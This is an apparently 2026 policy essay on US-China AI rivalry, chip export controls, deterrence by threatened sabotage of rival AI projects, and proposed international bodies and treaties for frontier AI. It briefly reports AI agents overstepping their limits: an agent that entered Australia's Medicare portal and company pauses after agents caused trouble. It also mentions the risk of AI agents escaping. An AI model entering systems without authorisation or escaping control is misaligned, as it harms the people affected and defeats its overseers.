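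In 1974, leading American molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists largely kept to it until they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the next year. The Americans gave up some months of work in a field they dominated. However, they were not competing with a hostile power, and the pause was short.

Current American policy looks more like the first case. Bessent said in May that China was far behind, yet in September he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", as NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports. President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. If even a substantial lead is too small to allow for caution, it is hard to say what size would be enough. Amodei himself now wants the frontier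 to slow down. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that leading companies will sometimes give up a few weeks, but both companies paused after their own agents had caused trouble.

### China's objection

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is an accurate description, since a Malaysian company must now ask Washington before it rents enough of its own chips to a Chinese customer. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation, saying the rule broke understandings between the two presidents (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

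Beijing also has an older and broader complaint. In January 2025 the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that American controls deprived developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress and that AI "should not be a game for wealthy nations and individuals" (Pakistan Today's *China to take action to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions* (2025)). China has its own reasons to say so, but the complaint has some force, because a limit of 750 chips applies to a company that analyses medical scans as well as one that trains hacking models. The rule does exempt the recommendation systems that shops and social media use.

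### Deterrence by threatened disruption

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the premise that states would fear a rival's large lead. The only state with superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Other states would therefore threaten to disable the project before either could happen. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and his co-authors also support chip controls and American competitiveness, but they think rivals will not tolerate a monopoly, and the military superiority that Amodei hoped for looks very much like one. Victor Gao, of a think tank in Beijing, said in September that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

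The threat to disrupt a rival's AI project can keep the peace only if states can see what the rival is building, can disrupt it, share some idea of what would provoke them, and can keep a clash from growing into a war.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than proponents of deterrence admit. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of years without one. Only about 27% of alarms would then be genuine, and a government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary project. If better monitoring cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, about 79% of alarms would be genuine.

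There is less agreement about whether a state could carry out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project, says that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects are vulnerable today and that protecting them would take enough time and money to slow them down. Mazarr seems to have in mind crippling a whole industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja seem to mean delaying one leading project, which is much easier. The vulnerability may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protected their projects well against sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise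 against protection so heavy that it looks like an escalation. This advice is hard to follow because developers also need strong security to prevent theft and keep AI agents from escaping.

A credible threat might still fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025) object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival disable it, so it may as well continue. Suppose success is worth 100, continuing costs 10, and stopping is worth 0. The state will continue unless the chance of disruption is above 90%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats aimed at the riskiest methods can be useful without stopping everyone. If the state could instead take a slower, unthreatened path worth 40, it would do so if the chance of disruption were above 50%. This is a good reply, though it assumes that rivals would leave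 the slower path alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one red line for deterrence, meaning a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with almost no human involvement. The analyst David Abecassis objects that this process could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months to years. They add that a vague line can still deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington has never specified exactly what would trigger retaliation. But crossing this line would be harder to notice than a grid failure, because automation spreads gradually inside a company and a developer could keep a few people in the process and deny having crossed it. Wiblin thinks full automation may be possible as soon as 2027, which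 would leave little time to settle what counts as crossing the line.

Mazarr worries most about escalation. He and his RAND colleagues foresee each side watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He says nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this form of deterrence rests entirely on the threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposals. They want to reduce it through talks about which actions would cross a line and through graduated responses that signal discomfort before anything severe happens.

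Proponents of deterrence by sabotage are right that governments may think of sabotage on their own, but it doesn't follow that announcing the threat makes things calmer. Mazarr notes that officials in both countries seem to see AI as a gradual contest, and he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly over many steps, with no single moment that gives one side absolute power. If he is right, a doctrine of preventive disruption could create the fear it is meant to manage. If he is wrong and there is a sudden jump, his objections to the threat still hold, but governments will be much more tempted to carry it out.

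He instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each makes its society and its AI industry harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it.

### Whether these strategies help or hinder an agreement

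Controls can help if the United States is willing to trade them away. Wiblin expects stronger controls to improve the US position if it ever wants an AI treaty with China, which is plausible because China badly wants the chips. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes technology threats before he meets Xi. The November rule, which came three days before their meeting in Shenzhen, fits that pattern. According to Global Times, which cites Politico, Bessent, the official preparing the AI talks, also pushed the rule through. This tough new control did not stop the two sides from talking, at least in the short run. The meeting went ahead, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes it as warm.

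But the United States loses some of its lead with every control it trades away, and officials who believe that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead will consider almost any Chinese concession too small. Beijing, which complains that the latest controls broke an understanding, may also conclude that Washington will impose new ones after any deal. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and the trade truce runs out on 10 January, so both governments will soon have a chance to show whether the controls are negotiable.

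The rule may help inspectors verify a future agreement, though its drafters probably did not intend this. It requires data centres to identify their customers, exporters to keep those records, and American companies to report what they ship to five countries. Inspectors would need much the same information about where chips are and who uses them. At present, only American companies and officials receive it, and China would be unlikely to accept their word for it.

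Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". On their account, states that fear sabotage would accept inspection to show that their projects are harmless. The earlier numbers support part of this, because better monitoring made most alarms genuine instead of false. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests the opposite for a threatened state. A government that expects an attack has reason to keep inspectors out, as Iraq had in the 1990s. With AI, it would have reason to hide the location and workings of its data centres.

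Mazarr's alternative has a related problem. He would protect the AI industry partly by hiding and dispersing it, but dispersal would also make its chips much harder for inspectors to count. His proposed promise not to attack would therefore be more useful if it came with a register of large data centres. A state could then open its sites to inspection without giving its rival a list of sites it felt free to attack.

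## Proposed institutions for assessing AI and setting standards

People have proposed many functions for international AI institutions. One is keeping a register of large data centres, which would require an institution that both the United States and China trusted. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, identified eight functions and grouped them into four possible institutions. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. The two schemes overlap so much that six functions cover almost everything in them.

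| Function | Institution in Ho and colleagues | Model in Maas and Villalobos | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build shared knowledge | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | The UN's climate panel |
| Set standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Norm-setting; policy coordination | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Check compliance | Possibly the same organization | Policy coordination; enforcement | International Atomic Energy Agency |
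| Restrict | Possibly the same organization | Enforcement | Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits exports |
| Build jointly | Frontier AI Collaborative; AI Safety Project | Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Share benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries |

Maas and Villalobos also describe institutions for emergencies. They cite the 1986 convention under which states give early notice of a nuclear accident, which is similar to the new incident channel between the United States and China but multilateral.

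Ho and colleagues asked which institutional functions would help when rivalry tempts governments to regulate too little. They concluded that only checking compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would clearly help, and that setting standards and building scientific consensus would not. This seems to slightly underrate scientific consensus, because evidence both sides accept could help create the shared fear on which restraint depends.

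### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate scientists, who read the literature and write drafts. Other experts comment on the drafts, and then governments do. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until they all accept it, but the scientists can refuse any change that contradicts the full report. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

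Governments find it hard to dismiss a report later if they have approved every line of it. But a full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

AI moves too fast for a six-year assessment cycle. By the central estimate used earlier, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, or nine times in six years. If that trend held, a capability that took 10^25 operations when an assessment began would take about 2 × 10^22 when it finished, which six or seven H100 chips could perform in 90 days.

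An AI panel also has less evidence and fewer earlier assessments to draw on than the IPCC had. AI companies own much of the evidence about their models and can refuse to share it, whereas anyone can measure the atmosphere. Maas and Villalobos add that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. Ho and colleagues concluded that a broadly representative AI commission might fail to reach a scientific consensus, and that smaller, less formal advisory panels might work better.

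### The two AI panels

The International AI Safety Report is closer to the informal kind. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. An interim version followed in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates between them. Governments nominate advisers to the writers, but the writers decide what goes into the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

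The UN panel that examined the Hugging Face breach is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, serve three-year terms and are supposed to be independent of governments and companies. They must publish an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Between reports, they can respond to events with thematic briefs, which get less scientific review.

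The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. The preliminary report covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes co-chair Maria Ressa's summary: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." She said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific support. This standard makes the report harder to dismiss, but it could also lead the panel to leave out a serious danger that only some experts expect. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

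Governments have objected to the panel for different reasons. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. During the earlier negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, a former negotiator for the developing countries also questions the panel's independence from industry, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding such people, however, would deprive the panel of knowledge about frontier models that outsiders lack.

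Bengio leads both efforts, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. The UN panel's main advantage is that governments that ignored a report begun at a British summit may find it harder to ignore one from a body they voted to create, though this advantage is smallest with the US government.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

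A scientific panel can describe a danger, but a country can still attract developers by tolerating it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade to make this costly:

1. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each participating state puts the standards into its own law. In one version it licenses models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, companies that do large training runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
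3. The IAIO checks whether the state has adequate laws and can enforce them. It then certifies the country as a whole.
4. Certified states refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.
5. In the strictest version, a state that does not apply these trade rules cannot be certified itself.

Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It does not punish anyone, but the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO standards. Governments also help each other pass these audits. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine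 and the United States went there to train staff.

Trager and colleagues point out that the number of air accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain much of this fall. Another precedent, the Financial Action Task Force, assesses countries' defences against money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose defences are weak. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that outside pressure changes laws, but it is hard to tell whether criminals now launder less money.

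The licences would cover AI that a company does not release, such as the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because regulators would examine a project before training began. But under the suggested limits, a data centre with only 320 H100s could use 10^24 operations to train a model in 90 days without a data-centre licence. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the regulator would have to learn of the project some other way. Trager and colleagues expected states to adjust the limits as technology improved.

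### Why states might join, and where the scheme breaks down

The main reason to join is access to markets. Suppose a country's companies could sell AI products worth 100 abroad each year, and meeting the standards would cost 30. If certified countries make up half the foreign market, staying out would cost the country 50 in lost sales, so it should join. But if a member with a quarter of the foreign market then leaves, leaving would cost the country only 25, so it should leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that such a chain reaction could start if a few key markets left.

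A country that cannot afford its own AI regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. A country with frontier developers could have its own regulator examine the companies and the IAIO examine the regulator. This would keep foreign inspectors out of the companies' offices and limit what they see.

It does not remove the problem entirely, since standard-setters also need information. The IAIO could keep a compute limit up to date only if companies revealed how much their training methods had improved. A government could recommend a lower limit without explaining why, but others would have less reason to accept the change.

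The scheme is weakest against the United States and China, the states that matter most. Both have large home markets, so losing foreign sales would hurt them less than it would hurt a small exporter. Trager and colleagues also observe that the great powers all wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons and had similar interests in aviation, whereas they disagree more about AI, and a rival might use the organisation to learn what American laboratories can do. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its riskiest projects to the armed forces.

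Customs officers would also struggle, because they can turn away an uncertified aircraft but cannot see whether an engineer designed a car part with the help of an uncertified model. An open-weight model doesn't have to pass through a port either. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods and that export controls would have to change. International trade law looks like a smaller obstacle. It allows restrictions that are necessary for safety or security and are not disguised protectionism, and Trager and colleagues think a well-designed scheme would probably qualify.

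The 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have domestic licensing and liability rules, which the IAIO could then harmonise. The United States still has no federal licence for frontier AI, and its main national arrangement, the White House accord, is voluntary. Until that changes, the IAIO would have very little American regulation to certify.

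### What exists in December 2026

No existing body does what the IAIO would do.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Nothing |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Public institutes, including the American one but not China's | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, inside or outside Europe | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, plus regular reports |
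| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, including China but not the United States | No power over members announced |

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where governments received the scientific panel's preliminary report. A second meeting is due in New York in 2027. The Dialogue gives every government a chance to speak, but it cannot adopt or enforce common rules. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to agree on such rules without delay.

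The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members changed the name in December 2025. The founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their experts jointly test the same models to check whether their methods give the same results, which is necessary before any treaty can require a test. Members have only the powers they hold at home. For example, the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers that sell in Europe, but this power comes from EU law and the other institutes do not share it.

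The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is the only one of the four arrangements designed to create legal duties about how states govern AI. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. It binds only states that ratify it, so the United States' signature in 2024 does not by itself bind it.

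The duties also have large exceptions. States need not apply them to activities that protect their national security, and the convention does not cover defence. For private companies, a state may use other measures instead of the convention's detailed rules. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could therefore comply and still leave most frontier training unregulated. A government that breaks the rules faces questions from the other parties, but no fine or trade ban.

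China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, but a treaty can create an organisation without giving it power over its members. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the organisation will be independent, be based in Shanghai, and work to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's report mentions no inspections, binding standards or penalties.

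Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. He is very unlikely to have meant it to replace the UN, since he said in the same speech that every nation needs a seat at the table. The UN's two bodies are currently the only ones in which both Americans and Chinese take part or could take part.

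### One central body or several

A single organisation would be easier for small countries, which cannot send specialists to meetings in Geneva, Shanghai and Strasbourg at the same time. It could also stop a government from taking each question to whichever body is likely to give the answer it wants. Exporters would benefit more from one certificate accepted across markets than from three accepted in different ones.

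A central body may be slow and hard to correct. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but it gained its leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its stronger inspection powers only in 1997. If governments give a central AI organisation a weak mandate, strengthening it may take decades. Maas and Villalobos note that very broad membership also tends to produce agreements that require little of anyone. Ho and colleagues expect a small club to decide faster, but warn that countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit later.

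Agencies within the same organisation can also have competing aims. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes UN agencies that compete for donors' money and lobby governments to enlarge their mandates in AI. Governments were wary of this, so they restricted the UN to administrative support for the scientific panel and declined to leave that support to the UN's technology office.

The best arrangement probably differs by function. Duplicate scientific panels cost little, and a second one may catch the first one's mistakes, especially if different people run it. Several groups can write standards if they accept one another's tests. Trager and colleagues suggest a global minimum with stricter rules among countries that trust each other. Certification needs to be more unified, because a country refused by one certifier could turn to a more lenient one. If the Shanghai organisation and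 a Western club each certified friendly countries, neither certificate would put much pressure on the other side's developers.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries must accept decisions about AI that are made elsewhere. The UN panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* (2026) reports that the panel also found that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) adds that developing countries often depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt.

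China's President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and said China would work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about 37 places for each of the 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN. The offer is modest, but even a few trained staff would help a health ministry that has no AI specialists. Joining China's organisation does not exempt a country from American export controls. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, a founding member, now need an American licence.

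Seats on the board of an international AI institution may help poorer countries less than they seem to, because those countries would get a voice but probably not control. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, since the leading states might otherwise stay away. Ho and colleagues doubt that access to good models is enough, because many countries first need schools, reliable internet connections and local companies that can put the models to use.

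These countries can still contribute language expertise that frontier developers lack. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train their models for only a small fraction of them, and translation errors can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A Kenyan institute can find a dangerous mistake in medical advice in Kikuyu that a laboratory in California would miss. Kenya already belongs to the network in which institutes compare such tests.

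They could also bargain together over access to their markets. In the earlier example, a dozen countries with 3% of the foreign market each would together hold 36%, enough to make a developer's home country pay 30 to meet their standards. But they would have to be willing to go without that country's products until it met the standards, which is hard for a country whose hospitals already depend on them.

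## Proposed institutions for limiting AI or building it jointly

Companies in a country with certified AI laws can still race within the standards. Some proposals would go further. An international inspectorate would examine the most dangerous projects, a treaty would stop such projects, and a joint project would have governments build advanced AI together.

### The nuclear bargain

Most proposals for an inspectorate take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency grew out of "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which built on his idea, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency's inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to civil nuclear technology, such as power reactors and radiotherapy,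 and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament.

The inspectors' job is easier because physics determines how much material a bomb needs. The agency assumes about 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors measure what a plant holds, compare the result with the operator's records and look for a gap of that size.

The bargain has held fairly well. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Sharing civil technology also carried a risk. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

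### Carrying the bargain over to AI

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, calls for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Every project above some level of capability or compute would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers release and secure their models. Projects below that level would need no licence. Companies could start by adopting parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

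This covers the inspections but not what states would get for accepting them. A country without frontier developers might wonder why it should support the agency, and a country that has some might wonder why it should let the agency inspect them.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a group of states whose members would make three commitments. They would hold their own frontier developers to common safety standards, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep advanced chips, cloud computing and dangerous models away from states outside the group. A central organisation would write the standards and send inspectors, and members would also review one another. A member that broke the rules could lose its supply of frontier chips and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes allowing only countries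 with certified regulation to import advanced chips.

O'Keefe's plan resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, except that the main winners from AI would also compensate the other members. He acknowledges two weaknesses. Expulsion matters little to a country that makes its own chips, as China is trying to do. The plan also works best if private companies build frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith, because a government that builds models for its own armed forces would have to police itself.

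### How chips and models differ from uranium

An inspector who finds 10,000 AI chips still has to learn what they are being used for, whereas an undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium is itself good reason to worry, because the material has few civil uses.

The theft of a model's weights is also harder to notice than the theft of plutonium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short. A limit on compute goes out of date as training methods improve, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from decade to decade.

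Private ownership of AI laboratories adds another difficulty. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, deal with governments that usually own or closely license the plants. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules.

Some differences between AI and nuclear technology make the AI inspector's job easier. Far fewer countries can make advanced chips than can mine uranium. A supplier can also let another country use a model over the internet without handing over chips or weights. It can later end that access by closing the account, whereas Canada could not take back India's plutonium.

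### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, want governments to halt the work instead of supervising it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty with these starting limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
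|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Smaller training run | Above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Cluster of chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Owner must keep it in a registered, monitored facility |

The treaty would forbid new training runs down to about 1/500 the size of the largest runs of 2025. People could keep using existing models, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. States would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into registered facilities. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

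Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore make little progress, at least with 2025 methods.

Better methods would change this, so the draft also limits research. If the compute required falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, work that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, and the same 16 chips could finish it in nine days. The treaty would therefore control or forbid research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on decentralised training and better AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* explains that narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. *Article VIII*,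 on the website If Anyone Builds It, would also cover any improvement in how efficiently people can use frontier models, including much ordinary engineering.

Research limits are probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new training method can start as an idea on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could enforce the limits through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They cite US secrecy around nuclear weapons research since 1946. That precedent is relevant, but nuclear physicists mostly worked for governments that could withdraw their security clearances.

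The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, though other states could join the council later. A technical body under it would track chips and, in an emergency, could immediately tighten a limit for up to 30 days. If a state broke the rules, others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and help the others ensure that it could not later build superintelligence. The United States and China seem unlikely to meet that last requirement if they left.

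Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also wrote it assuming that no existing model was catastrophically dangerous to run. If one were, they say, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. That assumption looked weaker by September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

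### Limits that wait for a warning, and limits built into chips

A conditional treaty would let developers continue until there were signs of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, recommends audits for developers above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. Governments that doubt the danger should find such a treaty easier to sign than MIRI's draft, because they can expect never to have to pause development.

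Whether this works depends on how early the warning comes. Suppose a warning sign appears six months before a system becomes uncontrollable, the institutes run tests every three months, and governments take two months to stop the work. At worst, governments stop it after five months, one month before the system becomes uncontrollable. If AI-assisted research shortened the six months to three, they could be two months late. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and because more chips will have spread in the meantime.

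The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly favour constraints on the development process. Their article *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Its companion, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The first argument depends on the second, because in the earlier repeated game restraint was worthwhile only when each side could detect cheating quickly. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rivals could not yet verify rules about work inside data centres.

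According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, another group of more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026 that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would run existing models well but lack some of the operations that training requires. Members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the pause could last a decade or more. Some training chips might remain in "scientific preserves" under international control.

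This would fix a weakness that Scher and colleagues see in their own plan. Under MIRI's draft, a state that broke the agreement would still have its chips and might build superintelligence before others could respond. If the training chips were gone, it might need ten years to rebuild. But replacing the old chips would take time, and inspectors would have to watch millions of them until then. Some of the new chips would have an approved model's weights built into their circuits, so the owner might have to replace the chip if someone found a serious flaw in the model.

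### The case against a ban

The US government opposes binding limits on AI. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and that Washington fears such limits would weaken American companies while China advances. That fear is a much better argument against the United States stopping alone than against a treaty that also binds China, provided the United States could verify China's compliance.

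A president would also have to submit any treaty to the Senate, where it would need 67 votes. Wiblin reports that Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Congress, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join them. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI calls a treaty "a non-starter" for this reason. He expects Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly after an AI accident that kills people, but says the technology to verify that China had stopped does not yet exist. An informal deal made in a crisis would be quicker than a treaty but less durable.

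OpenAI raised a different objection in 2023, arguing that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might fail. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but MIRI's draft partly supports the worry, because under it governments would register every half-million-dollar cluster and question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that the surveillance would be worse without limits on research. If training methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous and somebody would have to monitor those instead.

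The disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk and whether a ban would hold. Someone who thinks a ban would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5% will accept very large sacrifices to get one, but someone who puts that chance at 0.1%, or who expects the ban to collapse and leave the least careful state in the lead, will not.

### Three kinds of joint project

States could also reduce the race by working together. The proposals differ in how much of the race they would absorb.

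| Project | Who joins | Who controls the weights | Why outsiders might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory, like CERN | Any state that pays its share | Developers keep their own and give the laboratory access | It competes with nobody and publishes most of its results |
| Exclusive project (MAGIC) | Nearly every state, because the ban on rivals must be worldwide | The project alone | Members share the benefits, and no rival gets there first |
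| Weighted-vote consortium, like Intelsat | The United States and its partners, then other investors | The members jointly | They get access, profits and a vote |

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 European members. Each member has one vote, and the founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. A similar laboratory for AI would do safety research too expensive for a university. The United States and China might both join, since the laboratory would not build frontier models of its own. However, it would need access to other developers' frontier models, and every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. The laboratory also would not slow the race to build frontier models.

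Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on its development by anyone else. Companies could still build narrow systems. Unlike a plain ban, this would give states a way to eventually get the benefits of advanced AI. But Hausenloy and his co-authors set aside how governments would agree to the moratorium or enforce it.

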